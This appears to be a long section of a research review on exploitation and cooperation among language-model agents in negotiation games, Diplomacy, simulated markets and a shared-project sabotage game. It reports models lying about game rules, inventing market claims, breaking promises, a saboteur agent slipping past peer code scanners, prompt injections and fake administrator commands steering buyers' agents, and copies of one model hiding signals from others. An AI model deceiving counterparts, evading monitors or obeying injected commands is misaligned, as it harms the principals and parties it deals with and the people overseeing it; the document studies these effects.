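Several of these tests bring models from different developers together, but mostly as opponents. SwarmLeak tests one company's model against targets from others, and the Chameleon games put a GPT-5 rival among allies from Google, Meta or Alibaba. SNEAK's readers come from different developers than most of its writers, but they only judge hints. EnactToM reports results for one model at a time. MAGPIE's only mixed groups combined GPT-5 with GPT-4, both from OpenAI, and the paper describes their behaviour but gives no leakage rates. GPT-5 agents manipulated others in 50 per cent of cases and lied in 33 per cent, while 83 per cent of the GPT-4 agents were sycophantic. All three figures are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the researchers examined very few cases.

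Only Lupu and colleagues paired allies from different developers. They found that language models understood hints from another developer's model about as well as hints from a copy of themselves. This may not always hold. They also built simple programs that chose hints from a table of word associations. Two programs with the same table could use obscure hints that were hard to intercept, but two programs with different tables mostly misunderstood each other when they tried this. If copies of one model ever learn to use their shared background in this way, they will be able to keep secrets that a group of models from different developers can't.

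In two of the tests, a leak can lose the game. The Chameleon study comes closest to the definition of exploitation used for payoffs, because the allies win less often than the 23 per cent they could have had by revealing nothing. But losing a party game doesn't show how much a leaked budget or deadline matters to a principal. MAGPIE could measure this better, because each of its agents has numerical values for possible outcomes and a penalty for disclosure, but the paper doesn't report the agents' payoffs or how much leaks reduced them. Liu's bargaining experiment, which added one sentence of disclosure and recorded how the deal changed, is still the clearest measurement of this kind. The same method would work in MAGPIE.

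## Experiments on making agents harder to exploit

A developer can make its agents harder to exploit by training them differently, and a marketplace operator can help by changing the rules for how agents interact. Too much training can turn an exploited agent into an exploiter. Rules work only if the agents understand them and someone enforces them.

### Why ordinary training makes agents greedy

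Reinforcement learning tends to teach agents to defect when they train against each other. For each round of each practice game, the method adds up the points the agent earned from that round on, counting later points for less, and subtracts the average for comparable games. The result is the agent's advantage. The method then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative one less likely. This calculation doesn't account for the other player learning too.

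In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, defecting against a partner that is cooperating gains 2 points. The agent learns to hold back only if it loses more than that when the partner retaliates. Suppose the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and points in the next round count 90 per cent as much as points now. The partner's cooperation in that round is worth 3 points to an agent that cooperates and 4 to one that defects. Defecting therefore gains points overall unless it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating by at least 74 percentage points if the agent cooperates next round, or 56 if it defects again. By the rates Affonso measured, defecting lowers Claude Opus 4.6's chance of cooperating by 88 points and GPT-4o Mini's by only 49, so training against a partner like GPT-4o Mini would reward defection. In self-play, as the agent learns to defect more, its copies cooperate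 less whatever it does, so it has less to lose by defecting.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found this drift in small open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The study used three ten-round games: the prisoner's dilemma with its moves renamed A and B, a game in which two players divide items whose values both can see, and Trust-and-Split, which adds private information and lets the players talk.

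In each round of Trust-and-Split, both players draw rock, paper or scissors, and neither sees the other's hand. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then demands a number of coins. If the demands add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. If both players tell the truth and leave all the coins to the winning hand, they average 50 points each per round. If both always demand all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points, which is also the safe payoff.

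In all three games, every model earned about as much as greedy players earn against each other. In Trust-and-Split, the agents announced their hands truthfully but then demanded all the coins, so honesty alone did not make them cooperative.

### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment from small neural networks to language models. It is a form of opponent shaping that changes the credit a move receives in training:

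credit in round t = Aₜ + β · γ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round t and Bₜ is the other player's. The discount factor γ is 0.9 or 0.96, and β sets the strength of the added term. Ordinary training uses Aₜ alone. The bracket adds up how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The added term rewards moves that help the other player if the agent has done well, and moves that hurt the other player if it has done badly.

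Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, and that defecting has +1 for the agent and −3 for its partner. Let β be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. Ordinary training favours defecting. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, the added term is 0.81 times the partner's advantage. The credit for cooperating is then −1 + 2.43 = 1.43 and the credit for defecting is −1.43, so the agent learns to cooperate. If its advantage in the previous round was −2, the added term changes sign. The credits become −3.43 for cooperating and 3.43 for defecting, so the agent learns to defect. It therefore learns something close to tit-for-tat without being told to.

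Training requires both players' payoffs, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player sees. The method also needs careful tuning. When β was too high, agents could raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two losses is positive. The agent played an earlier version of itself in half of the practice games. Without this, the agents in the item game became greedy again.

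The main results come from one model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, which the researchers trained eight times from different random starting points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. The table shows average points per round in the other two games. In the item game, the unconditional cooperators and greedy players were simple programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on the two players' combined payoff, and the greedy players were models trained on their own payoff.

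| Game | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Agent's safe payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Cooperator | Greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 | 82.5 |
| Items | Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| Items | Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 82.5 |
| Items | Advantage Alignment | Its copy | 109.8 | 109.8 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
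| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 | 27.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage Alignment | Its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 | 27.5 |

Against greedy players, the cooperators finished 10 to 14 points a round below their safe payoff, while the Advantage Alignment agents finished about 1 point or less below it. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited the cooperators somewhat, which looks like a side effect of making them harder to exploit. Part of this comes from failed training, because two of the eight runs in each game produced greedy agents. If those two did as well against cooperators as other greedy players, the six successful Trust-and-Split agents averaged about 43 points and the cooperators about 44, so the successful agents did not exploit the cooperators. In the item game, the same calculation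 gives the successful agents about 131 points and the cooperators about 114. Two full cooperators would earn about 128 each, so the successful agents in this game did learn to take a little from a partner that never retaliates.

### Opponents trained to exploit one particular agent

A fixed greedy program is an easy opponent to guard against, so Piche and colleagues also trained agents to beat one specific opponent. They froze OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set it to reason only briefly, and trained the much smaller Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap kept growing. Sometimes the small model lied about the rules, saying that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted the claim.

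The same attack worked on GPT-5 Nano in a single run, which took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in access fees. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, so a low cooperation rate doesn't protect a model from being misled.

The researchers trained an exploiter against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, but it learned to cooperate. It could send any message, including false claims about the rules, and found no strategy that scored higher. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the matches against greedy players, because the exploiter could search for weaknesses. However, the exploiter was the same 7-billion-parameter model as its target, and a more capable one might find a weakness that this one missed.

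It is unclear whether the method works on other models. All three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B, another small open model, with the same settings ended in garbled output. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat had a similar effect to training in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

### A buyer that stops stating its limit

Advantage Alignment teaches an agent when to stop cooperating, but bargaining agents also lose by talking too much. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in six kinds of negotiation. Their method, SocialRL, gives the agent one reward at the end of each negotiation, based on how good the outcome is for its principal. In their Marketplace task, a buyer with a private reservation price negotiates with a seller. The buyer's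 reward is its share of the gap between the two sides' reservation prices, or zero if there is no deal.

Before training, the buyer stated its reservation price or budget in 62 per cent of its opening messages, and its opening offer averaged 95.6 per cent of its limit. After training, it almost never revealed its limit, and its opening offer averaged 36.1 per cent of it. Its average share of the gain rose from 17 to 84 per cent.

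Training changed both the disclosures and the opening offers, so the rise doesn't show how much the buyer had lost by disclosing its limit. Hiding the limit alone would have helped little, since an opening offer of $96 nearly reveals a limit of $100. The sellers also seem to have been easy to beat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without this training, took 98.5 per cent of the gain, which is possible only if sellers regularly accept prices close to their minimum.

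In a second price task, based on Craigslist listings, 53 per cent of the buyer's messages before training mentioned its private target price. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and eventually paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

The trained buyer also became less truthful. Hua and colleagues trained the model to imitate example negotiations, then trained it further on its own results. After the imitation stage, 30 per cent of its messages referred to market prices or comparable items, up from 4 per cent. The task gives the buyer no information about comparable prices, so it made some of these claims up. The researchers call this a limitation. A company whose agent made up such claims thousands of times a day might face complaints or legal trouble.

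Training on scheduling had a different drawback, which was that more negotiations ended without a meeting. An agent trained only on Marketplace arranged a meeting in 92 per cent of negotiations, and one trained on scheduling did so in 74 per cent. The share of negotiations that got the principal the best slot rose from 16 to 38 per cent, and the share worth nothing to the principal fell from 63 to 35 per cent. A failed negotiation scores zero, the same as a meeting in the worst possible slot. Meetings in the worst slot fell from about 55 to 9 per cent of negotiations, while failures rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A principal who would rather have an inconvenient meeting than none may not count this as an improvement.

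Tough bargaining in one setting did not carry over to all the others. Training on Craigslist listings raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. A company therefore has to test a hardened agent on each kind of negotiation it will handle. Hua and colleagues also combined the six skills in one model, which averaged 0.627 across the tasks, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1 and 0.708 for GPT-5.5.

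In a separate experiment on four of the tasks, the researchers trained the model to imitate negotiations in which the negotiator also guessed what the other side wanted and predicted its next move. This raised the average score from 0.454 to 0.546. Imitating the same kind of negotiations without the guesses raised it to 0.500. Asking an untrained model to make the guesses lowered its score to 0.353. Models that predicted the next move better also got better results, but better guesses about preferences made little difference. Similarly, Cosentino and colleagues found that agents in car negotiations worked out the other side's priorities but gained nothing from it.

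### Training against a counterpart that draws inferences

SocialRL rewards the final outcome and leaves the agent to learn that keeping secrets helps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, instead penalise disclosure directly and also train agents to resist manipulation.

In the leakage half, an agent replies to an opening message from a landlord, insurer, employer or similar party. A second model plays that party. It sees the conversation but not the principal's secrets, lists the private facts it can work out, and writes the next message. A third model, the judge, scores how recoverable each secret became, from 0 to 1 in steps of a third. The leakage score is the average of these scores, with each secret weighted from 1 to 3 by how much harm its disclosure would do.

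Suppose a tenant's agent has three secrets: the highest rent the tenant would pay (weight 3), the date by which the tenant must move (weight 2) and that the tenant has no other flat in view (weight 1). If the agent's reply fully reveals the rent, weakly hints at the date and doesn't reveal the third secret, leakage is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0)/6, or 0.61.

The reward is the reply's usefulness minus half its leakage, both on the same scale. A perfectly useful reply that leaks everything earns 0.5, and a secretive reply that achieves little earns 0.33, so an agent can't do well just by saying nothing.

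In the manipulation half, the agent chooses among three options, such as investment products, based on a shuffled mix of genuine evidence and planted claims, including fake reviews and false deadlines. It earns the most for choosing the option the genuine evidence supports and citing that evidence. The table shows results on scenarios held out from training, with two commercial models that did not receive this training for comparison.

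| Model | Leakage, before and after training (%) | Usefulness, before and after (%) | Correct decisions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 → 19 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 → 6 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 71 |
| Marin-8B | 57 → 13 | 51 → 62 | 52 → 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (untrained) | 11 | 66 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 (untrained) | 19 | 65 | 84 |

Qwen3-4B's leakage was 23 percentage points higher when the researchers removed the simulated counterpart's inference step and had the judge check replies directly against the list of secrets. Most of the improvement remained against Claude Haiku 4.5, a counterpart that these models had not been trained against. A persistent counterpart could still learn more than the scores suggest, because four attempts by the same counterpart, with different amounts of randomness, together recovered 26 to 39 per cent more secrets than any one attempt.

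Huang and colleagues describe two typical failures. In over-elaboration, an agent declines to reveal a secret but volunteers a supporting fact that gives something away. In what they call decision drift, an agent ignores the planted claims but still reasons from genuine evidence to the wrong option. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 66 per cent of the time after training, but 73 per cent when the researchers instead prompted the untrained model to think about its principal's interests. On PrincipalBench, another group's test of agents that deal with several parties, its rate of harmful failures fell from 42 to 12 per cent, but its rate of leaks fell only from 12 to 10 per cent.

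Two features of the training scenarios limit what the leakage scores show. Each exchange is a single reply, so the scores don't show whether a trained agent would keep its secrets through ten rounds of questions. Every scenario also lets the agent complete its task without revealing secrets. The head of the power company in MAGPIE couldn't do that, because its overloaded hub affected everyone's plan. An agent that has learned that secrets are never needed might withhold something its partners require.

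Training barely changed how honest these agents were. A judge model flagged possibly false or misleading statements in 500 replies from each model, and people checked the flags. At most 3.1 per cent of replies contained a false or misleading statement, with similar rates before and after training. By contrast, Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw honesty fall when they trained bargaining agents with a reward based on price, and SocialRL's buyer invented market comparisons. The difference in rewards is the most likely explanation. A false claim about another offer can improve a price but does not help hide a secret, so an agent rewarded for secrecy has less reason to lie than one rewarded for winning. Huang and colleagues also instructed their agents to be truthful, though the reward did not depend on truthfulness.

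### Rules that make cooperation pay

A marketplace where agents from many companies meet can't rely on every developer to train its agents well. *CoopEval* tests whether rules can protect agents without changing the models. Its six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. They played in every possible combination, including against copies of themselves, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest with another, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one wins a bonus. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points.

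In one-round games with no added rules, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game, which lowered its payoff. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects (also the safe payoff in these games) and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.14.

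The benchmark then added one of four rules. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, so they play five rounds on average. With a partner that never forgives a defection, a player that always cooperates earns 10 points on average. A player that defects from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

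In the reputation mechanism, each player gets a new partner every round and sees how that partner behaved in recent games. In a fuller version, the player also sees how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, how their earlier partners had behaved, and so on.

Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a third party whose plan is public. A good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player that delegates alone. A player that delegates then earns 2 if the other also delegates and otherwise earns what it would by defecting, so it never earns less than its safe payoff.

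Contracts let players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a lone defector must pay its victim 1.5 points, betraying a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. The victim also ends with 1.5, more than its safe payoff of 1.

Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan or contract, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table gives average payoffs on the same 0-to-1 scale. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

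| Rule | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | GPT-4o, −0.13 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | GPT-4o, 0.50 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.20 | Qwen, 0.40 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.09 | Qwen, 0.32 | – |
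| Mediation | 0.70 | GPT-4o, 0.24 | Gemini with reasoning, 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | GPT-4o, 0.45 | Gemini without reasoning, 1.14 | 1.00 |

Under all four rules, GPT-4o earned more than its safe payoff on average, so each rule gave some protection to the model that others had exploited. But the gains were uneven across models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned more than it would have from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, and its results improved once GPT-4o and Qwen, which still defected occasionally, became rarer. Contracts produced the highest average payoff but did not stop some agents from gaining at the expense of more generous ones.

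Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection eliminated GPT-4o, and the last cooperation ended with it. With any one of these rules, cooperative models spread and the groups ended close to full cooperation. Under suitable rules, then, companies that keep whichever agent earns most are favouring cooperation.

### What the theorem promises

The rules differ widely in practice, although one theorem covers them all. Tewolde explains the theorem for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. If a game has a stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium) and another outcome that would be better for everyone, then under any of the four rules the players can reach the better outcome in a way that is stable at every point in the game. For repetition and for reputation with the fuller record, the chance of another round must be high enough.

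In the *CoopEval* proof, all players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all switch to the worse one. This threat deters self-interested players because they would lose more from the switch than they could gain by departing.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Defection by everyone, whatever the others do, is still stable under all four rules, and no single agent can escape it by changing its own play. Tewolde points out that a model also has to recognise the cooperative outcome, choose it and carry it out correctly. Tewolde suggests that the rules differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to one choice, but with a reputation record the agent has to work out what the history means.

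### Why reputation works less well than repetition

When an agent plays the same partner repeatedly, it knows whether it provoked a defection. With a new partner every round, it sees only a record, and a defection there may have been greed or a fair response to someone else's greed. Groups that saw the fuller record did worse, although it should help agents tell these apart. In 58 per cent of their decisions under reputation, the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended, and it never justified a move as returning a favour. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

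*CoopEval* offers two further explanations. Free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and a few defectors can spoil everyone's dealings because all the other players have to judge a dispute that once concerned only two. The researchers also found that reputation worked better when the models saw shorter histories, which suggests that the models handled long records badly. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question.

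Many real agents will be in the reputation setting, because a personal agent that approaches hundreds of businesses seldom meets the same counterpart twice. Reputation also requires each agent to keep a recognisable identity. Del Giudice and colleagues advise hiding model names from agents, which is compatible with this requirement because a company's agent can have a record without revealing which model it runs on.

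### Who collects the payment

In *CoopEval*, the program that runs the game sees every move and transfers the points, so no agent can refuse to pay. Outside the benchmark, someone has to establish what each agent did and collect the money. With the example contract's payment of 1.5 points, cooperating is the better choice only if the payment goes through more than two thirds of the time. Doubling the payment to 3 would lower that threshold to one third, but an agent wrongly judged to have broken its word would lose more.

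Contracts also work only when an outsider can verify the actions they cover. A platform can check whether a supplier delivered on time, but it can't easily check whether a seller's agent told the truth about a rival bidder. Some losses also have no fair price. The researchers give the example of an item its owner is emotionally attached to, which a payment might not replace.

Mediation needs a third party that both sides trust to follow its published plan. If one of the companies runs the mediator, the other has reason not to use it. A platform that handles both sides' payments could mediate and also enforce contracts, but it would then hold a lot of information about both principals.

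Repeated play can deter exploitation without an outside enforcer, but only if the agents keep meeting. Tit-for-tat and agents trained with Advantage Alignment both depend on this, because they cannot punish a partner they will never meet again.

The tests of these rules did not include agents built to abuse them. Tewolde lists open questions that ongoing work is addressing, including whether stronger agents can exploit weaker ones under these rules, how the rules hold up against deceptive agents, and whether rules that help agents cooperate also help them collude against outsiders. For example, two sellers' agents that sign a contract to keep prices high are cooperating by every measure in the benchmark, even though their customers pay more.

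## Open-ended games, simulated markets and real deployments

In Affonso's ten-round games, Anthropic's models cooperated more than any other developer's. If that is a lasting trait, it should also appear when agents write their own messages, form alliances over many turns or run a business. Testing this would require models from different developers to face the same opponents under the same instructions often enough to average out luck. Researchers have observed agents doing all of these things but have rarely run that comparison.

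### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European great power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Each turn, the players negotiate, privately or in public, and then secretly write orders that all take effect at the same time. An attack often needs another player's support to succeed, so players need allies, but nothing forces an ally to keep its word.

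In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) describe software that turns the Diplomacy board into text so that any language model can play. To compare models, they had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Mistral's Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best.

The researchers also tracked whether four models kept their promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promise France had made, and another checked whether France's next orders kept it. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke.

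| Model | Developer | Not to attack (%) | Not to interfere (%) | To attack together (%) | To support another unit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 19 | 10 | 60 | 66 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 34 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| Mistral-Small | Mistral | 29 | 23 | 78 | 76 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 49 | 30 | 62 | 72 |

On average, Gemini broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent. Most of the difference comes from promises not to attack or interfere. These promises also matter most for exploitation, because a neighbour that believes them may leave its border undefended.

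All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or to give support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most, but some of the apparent betrayals were probably passivity or mistakes. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and before the researchers improved its prompt, Mistral-Small told its units to stay put 59 per cent of the time. The judging was also imperfect, since copies of GPT-4o agreed with one another on 84 per cent of test messages.

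### The story about honest models

The project became known through a more dramatic account, Every's *AI Diplomacy*, which launched the game to the public in June 2025. It describes o3 scheming and manipulating other models while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory, and its subtitle says the best models learned to lie and betray. This seems to fit Affonso's results, but it doesn't prove that honest models get exploited.

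The promise counts in the later paper don't test that story. They cover neither o3 nor any Claude model, and Duffy and colleagues don't count how often a player that kept its word lost territory to one that broke its word. Kimi K2 broke the most promises of the four models tracked and was among the strongest players, but four models are too few to show a link, and its opponents were small Mistral models that were weaker anyway.

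The paper's evidence points slightly against the idea that o3 owed its success to manipulating others. When the researchers had o3 and Kimi K2 play the same benchmark without messages, o3 finished 3.1 points ahead on a score that combines years survived and supply centres held. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Manipulation should have widened the lead when the players could talk. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

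One result in the paper fits the description of Claude as peaceable. Most models' relations with the other players worsened as the models gained territory, but Claude Opus 4's did not. This is some evidence about its diplomacy, but it doesn't show whether other players took advantage of it.

Duffy and colleagues tested credulity more directly in a staged position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials of each. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness hardly ever worked. A fake administrator's command planted in the message succeeded 31 per cent of the time, but that is hacking rather than exploitation. A success meant only that a power rated Turkey as something better than an enemy, so the test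 doesn't show that any power lost territory by believing a lie. It also can't show whether some developers' models are easier to fool than others, because the target was always the same model.

### Saboteurs in a shared project

In the AI Village project, agents from several developers share a group chat, and each has its own computer and a lasting memory. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game that the project's organisers set up for 12 agents, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The agents had to build a role-playing computer game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and those that rolled a one became saboteurs for the day. A saboteur tried to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

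Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, each on its second attempt. The other agents had built programs that scanned new code for egg-related words, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape instead of naming one. The other agents caught four saboteurs: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Haiku had announced its plan in the group chat.

These results don't show that Anthropic's models are the best deceivers. Five of the six saboteurs that Tekofsky names ran on Anthropic's models, so those models had most of the chances to succeed or fail. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled the one that would have made them saboteurs. Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to sabotage, and Sonnet 4.5 followed its example the next day, though both accepted the role when they got another chance.

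The clearest harm to a cooperative agent came from other agents' suspicion. Technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, and the others became wary of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur. The agents appear to have followed a single accuser without finding any independent evidence, whereas an agent in the lying-scout test could check one report against several others.

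### Buyers' agents and manipulative sellers

Simulated markets can measure the harm in money. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. The study valued a fully suitable order at twice its average price and any other order at zero.

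Suppose a meal usually costs $10 and a suitable one is worth $20 to the customer. If the customer's agent pays $11 for a suitable meal, the customer gains $9, but if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the customer loses the whole $11. Buying nothing gives a safe payoff of zero, so a seller can push the customer below the safe payoff only by selling something unsuitable or charging more than $20.

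The researchers wrote five kinds of manipulation into some businesses' descriptions. Three resembled advertising aimed at people: fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections with instructions on where to buy, so they tested the agent's resistance to hacking rather than its credulity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented reviews worked especially well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Because both the most and least resistant groups included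 OpenAI models, a seller could not have predicted whether a false claim would work on a buyer's agent just by knowing who developed it.

These results measure payments to the manipulative businesses, not customers' losses. A customer whose agent believed a fake award may still have got a suitable meal at a fair price. Because the tactics were fixed text, the test also doesn't show which developers' models would choose to use them when acting as sellers.

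Even agents that resisted lies tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the market. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, did so every time in some conditions. A seller that replies quickly can therefore charge more than its rivals without lying. How much this costs the customer depends on how much better the later offers would have been.

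### False claims that cost sellers nothing

Whereas the researchers decided which sellers would mislead in the Magentic market, the sellers' agents made that decision themselves in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. Before each sale, only the seller knew whether its product was of high or low quality. Buyers then publicly rated each purchase.

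The researchers set fixed prices. A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer, so each side gains $4 from an honest sale. A low-quality product costs $2 to make and is worth $4 to the buyer. A seller who passes it off as high-quality for $8 gains $6, and the buyer loses $4.

In a second version of the market, a seller could back its claim with a warrant, a deposit of $8. After the purchase, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller forfeited the deposit if the claim was false. A seller whose lie was challenged would lose $2 instead of gaining $6. The table shows averages over five runs of each version.

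| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales with a false claim of high quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit ($) | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain ($) | 776 | 1,485 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit the weaknesses of reputation systems without being told to. When questioned in the market without warrants, every seller said it planned to take advantage of the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. But bad ratings hardly hurt sellers at any time, because the buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on offer and did so. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have lied about every product, whereas the agents lied in about 13 per cent of their sales.

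Buyers were exploited in individual sales, but they still gained on average by trusting sellers. The totals imply that sellers made about 262 claims of high quality in each run without warrants, of which 46 were false. A buyer who believed them all gained about $2.60 per purchase on average, while one who refused them all would have gained nothing. Trusting every claim would have lost money on average if more than half had been false.

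If the totals for the market with warrants include deposits, the figures are consistent with no seller ever forfeiting one. The 14 remaining lies were then probably about products sold without a warrant. In that case, the rule worked by discouraging lies, as the payments for betrayal in CoopEval's contracts are meant to do, rather than by compensating victims.

GPT-4o played every buyer and every seller in this study, so the study did not test agents from different developers against each other. GPT-4o is also an old model, and in CoopEval it was the model that others exploited.

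### How much the set-up decides

Lei and colleagues also ran versions in which sellers could message one another and received news of a financial threat, such as rising platform fees or a price war. In the market without warrants, false sales fell from 46 a run to between 7 and 10, although the researchers had expected pressure to encourage fraud. The drop was larger than the effect of the warrants, but its cause is unclear because they added the messages and the threat together.

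Small changes to a prompt can have similar effects in Diplomacy. As Duffy and colleagues made their instructions to attack more forceful, the share of Mistral-Small's units that stayed put fell from 59 to 24 per cent. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. An observer could easily call the same model timid or ruthless, depending on which prompt it was given.

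The set-up mattered just as much in a study of pricing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had sellers of an identical product compete for customers who all bought from the cheapest. The sellers would together earn most if both kept their prices high, but either can take every sale by charging slightly less. A high price is therefore the cooperative move between the sellers, though their customers pay more.

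Language models set prices in two main setups. In one, the model saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices well above cost. In the other, the model saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each possible price. Two of these agents drove prices down almost to cost. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. The same kind of model could therefore look cooperative or competitive depending on what its operator let it see.

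The second kind of agent earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit against four standard learning programs, over 2,000 periods and in ten runs against each program. The programs learned slowly and often left their prices high, and the agent undercut them.

Another program did the same to an agent of the first kind. This program could work out from its rival's price what every other price would have earned. It stayed one or two steps below the agent's high price and took 71 per cent of the combined profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 periods. It was exploited relative to the profit the two could have shared, but not relative to its safe payoff, which is close to zero in this market because a rival can always sell at about cost.

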